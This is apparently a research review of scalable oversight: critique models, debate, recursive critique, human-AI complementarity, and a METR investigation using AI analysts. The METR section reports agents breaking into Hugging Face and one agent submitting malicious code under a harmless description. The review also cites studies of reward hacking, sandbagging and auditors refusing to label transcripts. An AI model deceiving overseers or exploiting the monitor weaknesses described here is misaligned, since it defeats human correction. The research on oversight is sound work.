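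## Supervisor models as aids to human judges

In many systems, a person reviews the supervisor's flags and makes the final decision, so the supervisor affects the outcome only if it changes what that person decides. It can point out an error the person would have missed, but it can also lead them to reject a correct output or accept a faulty one. Researchers measure the net effect by comparing people's judgements with and without a model's help.

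### Critiques of summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. They trained models to critique summaries that answered a question about a passage. People found about 50% more flaws in the summaries with the critiques than without them. In deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without. Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a better verdict, since a reader can list several small flaws and still misjudge the whole summary.

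Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested the idea on Python code written by ChatGPT. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on lines it flagged as faulty, and compared it with contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. They also rated critiques of the same code without knowing who had written each.

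The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons on natural errors in ChatGPT's code, and in more than 80% on errors that other contractors had planted. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted errors than people did. The planted errors were harder to find than the natural ones, unlike the planted errors in several later studies. The contractors who planted them had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, while somebody had already noticed the natural ones. Most of CriticGPT's training examples also had planted errors, which may have given it an advantage on them.

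A preference is weaker evidence than a detection rate. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, though they agreed more when given a description of the known bug.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of a quality score and a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques.

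Pairing CriticGPT with a person improved the balance between covering serious problems and avoiding invented bugs. The contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add new ones. Contractors kept or deleted most comments without editing them, and seldom added any. The resulting critiques covered the serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT's own and much more fully than those of unaided people. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than the unaided people's. In this experiment, contractors helped mainly by removing false flags rather than by finding errors the model had missed.

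McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers again without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. There was also no ground truth, so wrong critiques may have persuaded some reviewers.

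In a test that did have ground truth, the critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. The model had needed many attempts to solve such a hard problem, while the critic, an early version, had only one attempt at each critique. McAleese and colleagues suspected that this imbalance explained the result. Zhou and colleagues later found a similar limit without human judges, as more capable supervisors did little better on hard problems.

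### Hearing both sides

A judge who cannot check a critique could instead hear a debate, in which two models argue for different answers. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the model. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared both with direct answering, where the judge gets no help. Weaker models took the place of human judges, and the tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, code and logic.

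Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. Debate also beat direct answering on reading questions where only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

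In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) conclude from this study and two others that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. A debater can quote a passage the judge has never seen, but giving the judge the skill to follow a proof is much harder. Because the judges were models, it is also unclear how people would have responded to the same arguments.

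### Is it easier to critique a critique?

If a critique is hard to check, someone could critique the critique. Judging a review of a mathematical proof might be easier than judging the proof, because the review has already identified the steps that matter. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions.

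Some participants answered a question directly. Others wrote a critique, which meant reading two people's answers and reasoning and then giving their own answer. At the next level, participants read two answers and two critiques of them before answering. Accuracy rose at each level, going from 66% to 83% to 91% in mathematics.

But the higher levels also require more work. A critique of critiques uses two answers, two critiques and one final judgement, so Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took about the same effort.

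| Task | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

At equal effort, critiquing the critiques was better than voting on critiques by 0 to 4 points, and by 1.6 points on average, or one question in 64. Most of the improvement over a single answer therefore came from having more people work on the question. Other measures give somewhat better support to the claim that the task gets easier. In four of the five tasks, people needed less time to critique critiques than to critique answers, and their confidence never fell. They also did 3 to 9 points better than a simple count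 of the earlier answers, so they were not just following the majority.

Wen and colleagues then had the same people judge the work of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 72B, on harder questions. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 72B | English, 7B | English, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Model alone | 46.1% | 63.3% | 52.3% | 65.6% |
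| People reading two model answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| ...and two model critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| ...and two critiques of those critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who read two model answers beat the model in all four columns, although they were worse than the model at answering the questions on their own. This supports the idea that a less capable judge can improve on a more capable worker. Evidence that further levels help is thin. Adding critiques helped in three columns and hurt in one, while adding another level helped in one and hurt in three. The models also contributed a lot to the English results, where the 7B model's own critiques reached 61.7%, slightly more than people achieved from the same answers.

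Wen and colleagues removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, which made success more likely because people could often choose between a right answer and a wrong one. When models judged one another's work without people, they seldom improved on their first answers. Given two wrong answers, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer about 1% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 14% of the time. Critiques of critiques are therefore least likely to help with errors that both answers share.

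### Opportunity and risk

Help from a model is most valuable where the model and the person make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions from eight datasets to measure how often this happens, and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Several datasets contain questions like those a supervisor has to answer, such as whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, an agent's behaviour was suspicious, or a household robot should refuse a task. Others cover facts, cultural knowledge, logic puzzles, fairness between groups, and which of two replies a user preferred.

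Three people answered each question without help, and another three answered it with each of two forms of help. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer. Shi and colleagues then compared it with the answer from a model working separately.

- Opportunity is the share of questions on which the human answer is right and the model's is wrong.
- Risk is the share on which the human answer is wrong and the model's is right.

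Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the questions and unaided people on 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. In general, choosing between two sources can improve on the better one by at most the smaller of opportunity and risk. If either is zero, one source is at least as good as the other on every question, so switching between them can't improve on it.

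People's mistakes were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with Gemini 3 Flash's (0.60). On seven of the eight datasets, people correctly judged more of the cases Sonnet got wrong than Gemini did, even though people were less accurate overall. A less accurate judge can therefore be the more useful one to add, and the same is true when choosing a second supervisor.

The errors that people corrected varied by task. In reports from a simulated trading agent that had received insider tips, people mainly removed false alarms, as the contractors working with CriticGPT had. Sonnet called 31 honest messages deceptive that people judged correctly, and the reverse happened with 2. Sonnet also caught 4 deceptive messages that people missed. With the household robot, people mainly caught dangers that Sonnet missed. On tasks that specified the objects and actions, people refused 48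 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted.

These opportunities are probably larger than in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and dropped several because models already solved them almost perfectly.

### How help changed people's answers

In one form of help, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. People saw them in random order and without the model's confidence, so that they wouldn't just pick the answer it was most confident in. In the other form, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. The person could change Gemini's answers, and then answered the remaining questions and reviewed the combined answer.

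People's overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the candidate answers and to 64.5% with the smaller questions. But with the candidate answers, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. Gemini's help had a similar effect. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on those it got right. The table shows what these rates imply for all questions together.

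| | People right | Opportunity | Risk | Right if one always trusted the correct source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 78.0% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 72.4% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 76.6% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 71.4% |

The help removed over a third of the cases in which a person could have corrected the model. An experiment that reported only overall accuracy would have missed this and found the help roughly neutral. The loss matters most in oversight, where the person is there to catch the model's errors.

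One conversation from the deception dataset shows how this can happen. A user asked which statement about eating disorders applied to their demographic group, and the assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked for a definite statement about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. All three unaided people recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included both verdicts, and the rationale for the wrong one was that the assistant had truthfully admitted it did not know. Two of the three people who saw the candidates chose the wrong verdict.

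Offering an alternative did little to prevent such mistakes. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% of the time on users' preferences. Splitting the question into smaller ones did not guarantee that people thought independently either. On cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in the answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

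The effect on overall accuracy varied greatly by task. Both forms of help raised it by more than 30 points on fairness between groups, where unaided people did badly. The candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions and by 6.2 points on deception. The set-up may partly explain the fall on factual questions, because the assistants could not search the web and nobody recorded whether unaided people did. On unsafe detailed plans for the robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions, but it rose on safe plans.

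The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the help caused these changes. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate study in July and August 2026, and they have no record of assigning people at random. Some groups were also small, with just 11 people giving all the unaided answers about the robot. However, a less able group would probably have done worse on both kinds of question. With both forms of help, accuracy instead fell where the model was wrong and rose where it was right, as one would expect if people followed the advice.

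Small differences in procedure can distort comparisons between aided and unaided judges. Early in the analysis, the factual questions had about seven unaided answers each but only three aided ones. A vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, so the imbalance made the help look less useful than it was. On another dataset, the program that read the answers discarded a quarter of the unaided ones because of their format. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems.

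A supervisor model may help people more by showing evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Another option, which Shi and colleagues have not tested, is to ask for the person's own judgement before showing any advice.

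### Choosing between the person and the model

Another way to keep people from copying a model's mistakes is to have them answer without its help and decide afterwards whose answer to use. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for making that choice. One took the answer with the higher confidence, and another used the person's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a cutoff. A third used both confidence scores to estimate how likely the person and the model each were to be right.

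They tested these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below always using the better source. Across all test questions combined, the best rule raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 79.1%.

The rules failed because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and Gemini's with 0.68. For agreement among the three people, the AUROC was 0.64. Rescaling the scores so that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time does not solve this, because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

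Confident errors are the hardest to catch this way. On unsafe robot tasks, the rule that compared confidence rejected 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer five times out of five. With Gemini, one rule used the model's answer for every question, so it missed all 418 cases where only the people were right.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini read each question and predict whether a person or a model would answer it better. The instructions described patterns from an earlier study, for example that people are good at recognising scams and emotional manipulation. Across the eight datasets, following these predictions did no better than using only the model or only the people, and scored about 15 points below what perfect choices would have achieved. The patterns from the earlier study did not carry over well to the new tasks.

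### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people stop following a model that keeps misleading them depends on whether they learn the right answers.

In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an LLM, for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers told the LLM which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much people relied on the LLM after that experience.

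When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the model that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In one experiment, people followed LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

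The model's arguments for the right answer were more persuasive than its arguments for the wrong one only when people had been very confident in their own answer, so people had little protection from being misled.

These questions were unusually hard to judge without help. People in a trial group got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. The LLM was also trying to persuade the study's participants, whereas a supervisor is normally told to find errors. But people who review a supervisor's flags on research reports or medical notes often get no prompt feedback either, so they may not notice that the supervisor is unreliable. Including some outputs with known errors, and telling reviewers afterwards which they were, would give them that feedback. Jones and colleagues did not test this with supervisors.

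### METR's AI analysts

Sometimes there is too much material for people to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents looked for patterns and selected a small number of passages for the investigators to read.

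METR calls the analysts "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, much as some judging models accept a worker's account of its own work. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear.

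GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no case of an analyst lying to them, but were not confident they would have detected one.

They checked the analysts in several ways:

- They read selected passages themselves. This was slow because the passages made little sense without their context, and the analysts had written well over a thousand pages.
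- They compared the reconstructed times of events with exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.
- They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one, to see whether the transcripts covered the whole incident.
- They changed the analysts' instructions during the investigation, which improved the results somewhat.
- They had another analyst review the account of the malicious code. It replied that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents had approved it.

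The check against OpenAI's exact times was the strongest, because it used information that did not come from the analysts. A second analyst running the same model was a weak check, because it could have the same bias as the first. METR believes that a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But it also thinks the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI, and it is less sure of its conclusions than it is for simpler incidents.

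METR did not measure how often its analysts were wrong. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested models on a similar task, using agent transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a high score, and around 80% of cases of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. Two other models refused to label the transcripts.

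Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not yet suitable where nearly every case has to be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. When misbehaviour is rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% makes most flags false, and a person who read every flagged transcript would still miss a fifth of the sandbagging. For an estimate, nobody needs to know which flags are right. If *s* is the share of runs that the auditor flags, *d* its detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of runs with misbehaviour is

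(*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If the auditor flags 12.5% of runs, the estimate is 7.5/75, or 10%. The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate when misbehaviour is rare. If 5.75% of runs are flagged, the estimate is 1% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only about 0.3% with a rate of 5.5%. People therefore still have to label a sample of transcripts from the agents in question to measure the two rates.
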